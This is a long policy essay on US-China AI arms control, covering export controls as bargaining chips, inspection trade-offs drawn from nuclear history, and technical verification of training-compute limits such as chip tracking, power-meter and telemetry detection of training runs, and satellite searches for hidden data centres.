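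Supporters of using export controls as leverage can point to a 2025 deal between the United States and China. In September the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China widened its rare earth controls the following month, and in November both countries suspended their measures for a year. The law firm Jones Day (2025) describes China's suspension as given in exchange for the American one. Governments can therefore bargain away export controls, even though they justify them on grounds of national security.

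The goods are also valuable. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) reports that, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee count, the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 H200 and comparable AMD chips for companies linked to China by 11 May. The chipmakers had asked for more than 3.4 million. On Epoch AI's middle estimates, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the licensed chips alone would have added over 40% to that stock.

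China cannot easily replace the foreign machines that its chipmakers rely on. Among the most important are deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. Using older machines for advanced chips leaves only about 40% of the chips usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that FDD Action, a group that supports tighter controls, calls these machines "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

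This shows that the controls hurt and that the two governments are willing to trade them, but they have not yet traded them for restraint in AI. The 2025 swap exchanged one trade restriction for another, and Washington granted the H200 licences without asking for any such restraint.

The opposing view is that controls harm the talks and push China to make its own chips. The broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that local suppliers' share of chip-making equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Chinese chipmakers have also bought machines ahead of expected bans, and now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to encourage companies to use domestic processors. When Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping, about 600,000 of the chips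 were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

The equipment figures do not prove that the controls caused the shift, because China was already subsidising its chip industry and had set self-sufficiency targets by 2015. But they fit the argument, since a factory that might lose its foreign supplier has a strong reason to try a local one. The chips in Hong Kong are a more serious problem for the leverage argument. A reward has to appeal to the government that makes the promise, and Beijing seems to value an independent chip industry more than the chips its companies want to buy.

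There is less evidence that controls sour AI talks. The 2024 mineral ban shows that Beijing retaliates, but so far it has done so through trade. Its Foreign Ministry warned of countermeasures after the November rule on renting chips, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, but on 24 November Beijing extended the suspension of the mineral ban. Talks on other dangers have fared worse. In 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

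If controls speed up self-sufficiency, their value in a bargain shrinks every year, and a government that means to trade them should do so soon. Congress may make that harder. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar the sale of most remaining DUV machines to China and stop ASML from servicing those already there. Without maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Critics reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and learn from them. Lawmakers will decide in the coming weeks whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. A ban written into law would make the threat more credible, but the president would need Congress to lift it and so could promise Beijing less.

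### Who should pay whom

The right inducement depends on which side loses more from the rule. China would lose more from a cap on training that kept the American lead, so chips would be an obvious compensation. But chips would also help China close the gap that the cap protects, so American supporters of the cap might well refuse to offer them.

A rule requiring both states to declare large training runs would burden the United States more than China, so China would need to offer something in return. It could suspend its mineral controls for five years instead of two months, giving up an important means of pressure but no computing power. China could easily reverse the suspension, which would help guarantee US compliance but make China's own promise less convincing.

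For other states, a club like the Montreal Protocol could work better. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after President Eisenhower's 1950s Atoms for Peace programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together deny chips and other essential inputs to states that stay out. A country such as Malaysia, which hosts data centres but makes no leading chips, would lose a great deal by staying out.

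The Montreal trade limits worked because the main producers of CFCs were already members. If the United States formed a chip club without China, it would deny chips to a rival that can make some of its own and could also supply other outsiders. Hatz also notes the criticism that such a club could deepen the divide between states with advanced technology and those without, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. Washington and Beijing would probably have to agree first and then offer the terms to everyone else.

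### Helping a rival to be safe

Safety technology is an unusual inducement because the giver also benefits when its rival uses it. The standard example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. The Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know how they worked in principle, partly through a Pentagon official's public speech in 1962, because it did not want a Soviet officer to be able to start a war alone.

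In the 1990s the Clinton administration declined to share the locks with China because officials feared that China would learn too much about American weapons from them. But in the same decade, American and Russian laboratories worked together for years to protect Russia's plutonium and enriched uranium from theft.

A 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, explains the difference by the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. The idea behind the early locks was simple enough to convey to a hostile state in a speech. More complex safety devices require engineers to work together and reveal sensitive details, which governments allow only when they trust each other. By the 1990s the locks had become much more sophisticated and were built deep into the weapons. American scientists had working relationships with their Russian counterparts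 that allowed them to cooperate on complex matters, but they had fewer such relationships with Chinese scientists.

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Contacts between the weapons laboratories collapsed at the end of the 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement there. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

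RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It recommends early contact between specialists, because later cooperation may depend on it, and warns against help that would also make Chinese models more capable. That risk is large in AI because training a model to follow its developer's instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. RAND therefore considers it safer to share procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents than technical methods.

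Anthropic's Mythos, a model built in 2026 that the company judged too dangerous for public release, shows how hard it can be to share the benefits of AI without also sharing its dangers. Anthropic let selected organisations use a limited version to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Chinese officials also asked for access but did not get it, according to a contributor to ChinaFile. Access would have helped China protect its power grids and hospitals, but it might also have helped Chinese hackers find weaknesses in American ones.

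Another ChinaFile contributor suggests that the two governments might first agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people from using an AI model's advice to order the parts of a dangerous virus. On Ding's account, this is the easier kind of help to give. A list of dangerous sequences would need careful handling, but the principle of checking orders is simple, and neither government would have to show the other how its models work.

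## Agreeing how much inspection each side will accept

Good terms may make a government willing to sign, but it will still want to know whether its rival is complying. Satellites and spies can sometimes reveal this. When they can't, one side has to let in the other's inspectors, who will see what else a building holds while confirming that it holds no forbidden weapons. Governments have refused inspections for this reason even when they had nothing forbidden to hide.

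Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory around this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. They start from the premise that arms races waste money. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals that agreed to keep the same balance of power at lower cost would both be better off. Such deals are usually said to be rare because states fear cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory. Coe and Vaynman therefore set out to explain why states so seldom do.

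### The two requirements

In the model, one state (here, the host) could secretly arm, and the other (the inspector) rewards it with better terms as long as the host does not arm. If the inspector detects arming, the reward stops and the two return to the arms race or war they would have had without a deal. An appendix shows that the results are similar when both states can arm and inspect each other.

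A deal must first meet a transparency requirement: cheating must not pay. In simpler letters than the original, this means

δ[q + p(1 − q)]V ≥ δqG − k.

The right-hand side is the host's temptation to cheat in one period, and the left-hand side is what it risks by doing so.

- **k** is what an attempt to arm costs the host.
- **q** is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period.
- **G** is how much better off the host would be if newly armed than if caught.
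- **p** is the chance that the inspector detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- **V** is what the deal saves the two states together, and so the most the inspector can offer as a reward.
- **δ** is the weight a state gives to the next period, as in the repeated game.

More inspection raises p. If inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, some level of it would always make a deal possible, even if the host could arm quickly and the inspector could respond only slowly. An inspector that saw everything would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race.

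But inspection does reveal other things, so the deal must also be safe for the host:

1 + δA + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

A is what the inspector could get by starting a war or arms race with what it has learned from inspections. E is what the host could expect if it expelled the inspectors and began to arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, and 1/(1 − δ) is the total value the two states can divide, now and later. If A grows too large, no division satisfies both, and the inspector would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

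Suppose δ is 0.9, so there is 10 to divide. Without a deal, the inspector would get 5.5 and the host 4, so the gain from a deal, V, is 0.5. A newly armed host would get 8, so its gain from arming, G, is 4. An attempt to arm lowers the host's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.26. If the inspector's own spies and satellites have a 30% chance of detecting an attempt, the host risks about 0.17, which is less than the temptation, so it will cheat. To deter cheating, the inspector needs a detection probability, p, of at least 53%, so it must ask for access.

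With these numbers, the security requirement holds only while A is below about 5.71, so inspectors can safely learn things worth up to 0.21 in a conflict. The table compares a site with few other secrets and a site with many.

| Other secrets at the site | Conflict payoff that moves from host to inspector for each 10 points of p | Lowest p that deters cheating | Highest p that is safe for the host |
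|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.02 | 54% | 100% |
| Many | 0.10 | 60% | 51% |

In the second row, no level of inspection satisfies both states, so they make no deal even though both would gain from one. The lowest p also rises there, because a host whose secrets have leaked has a worse fallback and more to gain from arming. A more tempting breach also raises the lowest p. If a newly armed host got 9 instead of 8, the inspector would need a p of 75% before any secrets leaked.

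The numbers are invented, and the model optimistically assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

### Palaces, warships and missile factories

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and destroy its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq obstructed them for years, and senior American officials took this as evidence of guilt. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

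Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections to protect his regime and his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The inspectors had good reason to visit his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was in charge of both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the latest request would endanger the regime.

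Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war. The claim about inspection is plausible, but the claim about war is less certain, because Washington also wanted Saddam gone and a clean report might not have changed that.

Between the world wars, the trade-off helped to decide which weapons states limited. Battleships were easy to recognise and took years to build, so the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any large breach of the naval treaties without inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscripts and airliners could quickly become soldiers and bombers. France wanted inspections, and Allied officers had shown they were feasible by supervising German disarmament. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and if France had learned this,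 it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but disclose more American secrets. The agency expected the United States to learn more about general conditions in a closed society, and the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from a close look at atomic research.

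By the 1980s the missiles that the INF Treaty would abolish travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The Reagan administration proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors could use them to study American stealth technology. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even Kellogg's cereal plant to Soviet inspectors. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether.

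The negotiators settled on visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, so American engineers devised an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed canister and showed nothing else. Soviet leaders had meanwhile become less worried about inspection. In 1986 General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned the Politburo that inspections in Europe would expose weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians outvoted him because they had come to suspect that the army was hiding its own incompetence.

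The scanner is the best evidence that careful design can ease the trade-off. The Politburo vote is more of a problem for the theory, because it followed partly from a change in the leaders' opinion of the risk. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, researchers can use it to explain almost any outcome unless they establish those beliefs independently. Coe and Vaynman do this with archives for Britain and the United States, but they had much less evidence from the Soviet side.

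### A ban without inspectors

Governments that cannot agree on inspections sometimes sign treaties without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments could not inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

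Even this discovery did not produce an inspection system. Coe and Vaynman cite the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. Later talks on inspections also failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and export controls, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). The convention may still have discouraged other states, but it gave the Soviet Union cover, since membership made its programme seem less likely and imposed almost no burden.

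### Three inspections or seven

In the best-known dispute over inspection, in early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering up to three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, recalled that the United States had once insisted on between 12 and 20.

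Neither side's number of inspections, seven or three a year, came from science alone. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) contains notes of a White House meeting at which officials spoke of about 60 suspicious events a year. Seven inspections would have covered about one event in nine, and three would have covered one in 20. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone had the same seismic data but judged the risk differently. McNamara thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. McCone thought that the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series of tests undetected under the proposed system.

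Khrushchev objected that inspectors would spy. According to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, he withdrew the offer that July and compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. His concern had some basis. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on new monitoring technology, notes that when the superpowers did inspect each other, their teams routinely had an intelligence component.

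The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, judges that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making such tests routine.

In July 1965 the US arms control agency calculated that, with better instruments, three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, according to ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968). The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded. They argued that a few inspections would make little difference, since nobody would ask to inspect the site of an undetected test. By then Moscow rejected any inspections, so American agreement alone would not have produced a treaty.

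### What counts as adequate

The Joint Chiefs said they did not oppose a test ban with adequate verification, but "adequate" has no technical definition. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a history of American test-ban policy from Eisenhower to Clinton, finds that assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement. Daley concludes from it that instruments limit what a government can detect, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

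How much an undetected breach matters depends on which state commits it. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* illustrates this with a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs. If China had 200 to 300 weapons and secretly made material for 30 more, the strategic balance would hardly change. For a state with no weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal.

Opponents of an agreement can also exploit uncertainty about whether cheating would be detected. Around 1960 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. The effect is real, but, as Daley explains, its practical importance depended on guesses about geology, whether anyone could build such a cavity, and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the guesses most favourable to a cheat and treated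 any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, argues that they also misrepresented the uncertainties, and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several US administrations to give up testing.

Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that governments quarrel at home over verification only because of the trade-off, since without it they could give the most suspicious faction all the inspections it wanted. The dispute of 1963 supports both accounts. Fear of espionage explains Moscow's refusal well, but it does not explain why McNamara and the Joint Chiefs drew opposite conclusions from the same improvement in seismology.

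Scientists can narrow such disputes by testing methods together before negotiators commit themselves. The physicist Pierce Corden recounts that in 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva drew up a plan for checking a full nuclear test ban using seismometers and radioactivity monitors. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both blocs worked out how to exchange and analyse data from stations around the world. They ran trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995.

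The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of what they had developed. Its monitoring system also listens for sound waves in the sea and the air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. By then negotiators could debate a system that already had a track record. Even so, when the US Senate rejected the treaty, some senators said that nobody could verify it.

### What a data centre would give away

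Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to an agreement much like the hypothetical declaration rule, except that a jointly governed secretariat would also monitor the large runs. The secretariat would compare records of chip use with other evidence and ask for access when it found inconsistencies.

A large run is hard to hide, but the cluster that performs it may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check that a run stayed under the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitor would then also learn how fast a state could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

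The American and Chinese governments would fear different losses from inspection. Companies own most American data centres and journalists write about them, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning inspection should be less dangerous for the United States. But Chinese inspectors would see the leading laboratories, much as Soviet inspectors would have seen the leading atomic research in 1951. American inspectors would probably learn more about China's general condition, because its system is more closed.

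New technology should let a state check more while entering fewer buildings. Daley accepts this but argues that spies can use the same analysis. Even a series of confirmations that a laboratory complied, with no other detail, could reveal the timing of its experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, they could reveal when a new model is due. A host state must also consider what future AI systems might extract from data it hands over today.

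Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. A host that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves the inspector less sure that the host is complying. Politicians in the inspector's country then cite this doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access and gives the host more to fear.

Parts of this cycle appeared in the earlier cases. In Iraq, the United States kept asking for more access and treated each refusal as a reason to ask again. During the Cold War, according to Coe and Vaynman, Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. In AI talks, the counterpart of the underground cavity might be a training run split among dozens of small data centres, or among companies that each stay below the threshold. Such evasions are possible in principle, and some would expose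 real defects in an agreement.

One way to tell whether objectors want to improve an inspection proposal or block it is to ask how large a hidden run the system must catch, how soon and with what probability. Someone who will accept no figure is objecting to the agreement itself. Governments can try a proposed inspection on their own laboratories first. American officials did something like this on paper in the 1980s, and it led them to a proposal that both sides could accept.

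Daley's first proposed remedy is to design monitoring so that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the host verify what the monitor collected and kept. He calls this property filterability, and the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory had it to some degree. Recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system would withstand a determined state. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that a device's owner may have to reveal how it works to prove that it collects only what the parties agreed. Filters also can't control what intelligence services infer from other sources.

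He also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible evasions against scenarios agreed in advance. The panel would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep its methods secret, so that cheats could not learn from them. If the parties did trust the panel, they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement came close. Tests should start before official positions harden, perhaps as parallel national exercises, and run in short cycles, because AI is developing too quickly for another 20-year process like that of the Group of Scientific Experts. Finally, the parties need penalties agreed beforehand and a fast way to challenge a suspicious training run, or they will learn of a breach only after the model exists.

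These measures would slow the cycle without ending it. The threshold will become outdated because better algorithms get more from the same compute, and models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer after training. There is also no instrument that can determine how much risk a president should accept.

Daley's case also assumes that both governments value warning of each other's progress more than secrecy. A government that is behind usually will, but one that expects a small head start to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to agree to inspection. The United States would therefore have to doubt that its lead would last before it let China monitor a data centre in Tennessee.

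## Checking limits on AI development and catching a breach in time

Once two governments have agreed which buildings inspectors may enter, the inspectors need ways to check that each state is keeping its limit and to detect any breach while there is still time to respond. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that somebody must monitor every collection of chips large enough to break the rule. Inspectors would then have to watch the chips that states have declared, keep new chips from being moved to unmonitored buildings, and find any that a state has hidden.

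*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, could show compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judge that most technical instruments for verification need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without them. Scher and Thiergart work at MIRI, which wants an international halt and so has an interest in showing that states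 could check one.

| Job | Usable now | Needs research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch declared chips | Inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Network recorders, tamper-proof sensors, secure chips | The operator controls the building |
| Keep new chips from escaping | Records and inspections at a few factories | Chips that report their own location | Does nothing about chips already sold |
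| Find hidden chips | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Ways to detect small sites | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals for international agreements and found that they deal mainly with declared chips and less with the other two jobs.

### Watching declared chips

Inspectors could start by visiting each declared data centre to count its chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin this immediately. A count shows where the chips are, but not what they are calculating.

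To check for a forbidden training run without reading all the code, inspectors could have the operator declare each job, check a sample, and add up how much of the site's capacity the declared jobs used. The Huawei data centre at Horinger, with capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, could supply about 194 million chip-hours in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million. If inspectors can match 70% of the capacity to other work, the 58 million chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden run. Over a whole year, though, such a run would take up only a tenth of the site's capacity, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% to rule it out.

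Inspectors could check a declared job by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it and comparing the results. This needs computers that both states trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state should supply and operate the chips, while the host controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves it. They list building such a facility as an unsolved problem.

Checking that the declared jobs are the only ones requires measuring what the chips do. The chips themselves could provide the most precise record by signing a certificate of the code and data they had used. But the operator controls the building, a rival's companies may have designed the chips, and manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in finished hardware. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current AI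 chips would resist a determined state. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, because states could attach them to existing chips. A recorder on the cables between chips would log a random sample of the traffic, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Both states would first examine the design, then take apart some finished devices to look for hidden functions. Scher and Thiergart also favour a cruder device that limits how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips, perhaps 128. The chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently help train a large one. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

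Koopmanschap and Barten regard monitoring declared chips as a technically solvable problem, partly because the operator can, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. That is a low standard, since a state that switched off its data centres would lose the income and services it built them for. The two researchers say they assessed only technical feasibility and left out commercial and legal obstacles.

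### Two tests of workload monitoring

Two studies from 2026 tested whether inspectors could recognise training from physical measurements alone, without seeing a company's code, data or models.

A cluster that trains a large model alternates between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a meter on the building's power supply, outside the operator's control, would reveal this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated some sites that were mainly training a model and others that were mainly answering users' requests. Because the rhythm drifts in practice, they tracked it with a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave research to find faint, drifting signals.

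The program examined five minutes of readings at a time and was set to give false alarms on 1% of samples that contained no training. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and needed only two meter readings a second to do so.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising a run. Most barely worked, but the most effective one hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples. Inspectors would watch for longer than that, and over a full day the program caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000. Watching for longer than a day would have caught very few of the others. In a small training experiment, an operator using this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

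These results are promising for a cheap instrument, but they come from simulations, and the researchers had to invent their own model of how a site uses power when it answers requests. A program that detects a rhythm also cannot measure the size of the run, so it would suit a rule that forbids all large training at a site better than one that allows training up to a threshold. Some innocent work has a similar rhythm. Even at the measured false-alarm rate, inspectors who ran a new one-day test every day at each of 1,000 sites would have about one false alarm a day to investigate.

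Nvidia processors already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 programs on nine models of chip, and used them to build a statistical model that distinguishes AI training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

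Over five rounds, researchers invented disguises, retrained the detection model on them and tried again, using 20 types of disguise in all. The model always recognised a disguise that it had seen in training. Its detection rate ranged from 43% to 87% for new disguises made by an evader who knew how its previous version worked. It caught more than 99% of disguised runs on groups of chips working together, which matter most for frontier training, but the groups had no more than eight chips.

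This method depends on readings from inside the chip, so it fails if the operator can falsify them. Preventing that would take the kind of chip security that Baker and colleagues consider unreliable today. The external meter avoids this weakness but gives much cruder information. In both studies the researchers devised the disguises themselves, and a state with a large budget and a strong motive might find better ones. The tests therefore show that hiding a training run at a monitored site is difficult and can be costly, but not how often a state could succeed.

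### Keeping new chips from escaping

Monitoring declared sites is of little use if a state can fill an undeclared one with new chips. This is easier to prevent because a few companies control key steps in the supply chain. TSMC makes almost all the leading chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its place in a monitored data centre. States would block transfers to anywhere else and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

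Scher and Thiergart describe a more automatic method, in which chips report where they are. A chip would reply to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. The method reveals only a rough location and requires no visit, but someone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make it appear to be elsewhere.

Lowering the compute threshold does not fundamentally weaken factory tracking, because inspectors follow each chip whatever the size of the cluster it joins. A secret factory for frontier chips is unrealistic for the next few years because such a plant is too large and complicated to build in secret. But the agreement would have to cover Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the harder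 part of the problem. An inspector at a Chinese chip plant would see much that Beijing wants to hide from a government trying to hold back China's chip industry.

### Finding hidden chips

Tracking new chips does not account for the millions already sold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI study, concludes that tracking production is considerably easier than locating those older chips. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they lack the usual sales records.

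Company records are a good starting point for tracking AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would cap a hidden cluster at roughly a million chips, far more than the 29,000 or so H100s needed for a 10²⁶ run in 100 days. Ownership records also don't necessarily show where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the sites that hold about 15% of them, though it looked only for the largest sites.

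Satellites can find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is recognisable. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings that small have. The rooftop equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

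The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The study shows that detection works at 10 megawatts, but four smaller sites are too few to show that it must fail at five. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than they disclose. Electricity records could narrow the search, but only if the suspected state's power companies cooperate.

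How much the limit matters depends on how much computation the rule allows. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives other governments time to notice. It could complete a run of 10²⁴ in three days. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a set threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Satellite monitoring might work fairly well for enforcing the highest of these thresholds and hardly at all for the lowest.

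All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the upper end could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month, though it would be hard to conceal.

People may therefore be the best source on hidden sites, because a large project needs builders, technicians and researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers first among mechanisms for finding covert projects. Scher cites an American financial regulator that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported wrongdoing, and suggests that states could offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family. Baker and colleagues agree that such programmes need little preparation but warn that nobody knows how well they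 would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

A tip is more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. An AI agreement could include the same right, but no member of the convention has ever used it, which suggests that governments are reluctant to do so.

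If the factory controls hold, inspectors would need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no more could reach a secret site. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for buildings in any case, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and the chips come from a narrow supply chain.

### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of compute and that compute has to be in a few large sites. Barnett describes how both conditions could fail.

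Distributed training uses many separate clusters, linked by a network, to train a single model. If it became efficient enough, a state could combine sites that inspectors do not monitor because each is too small. Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller sites, but this would make the agreement more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic between sites, though a competent adversary might be able to disguise it.

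Better algorithms have a similar effect without any deception. Researchers' estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how many H100s it would take, at these rates, to train in 100 days a model as capable as one that required 10²⁶ operations when the agreement began.

| Years since the agreement | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 60-fold a year |
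|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 8 |

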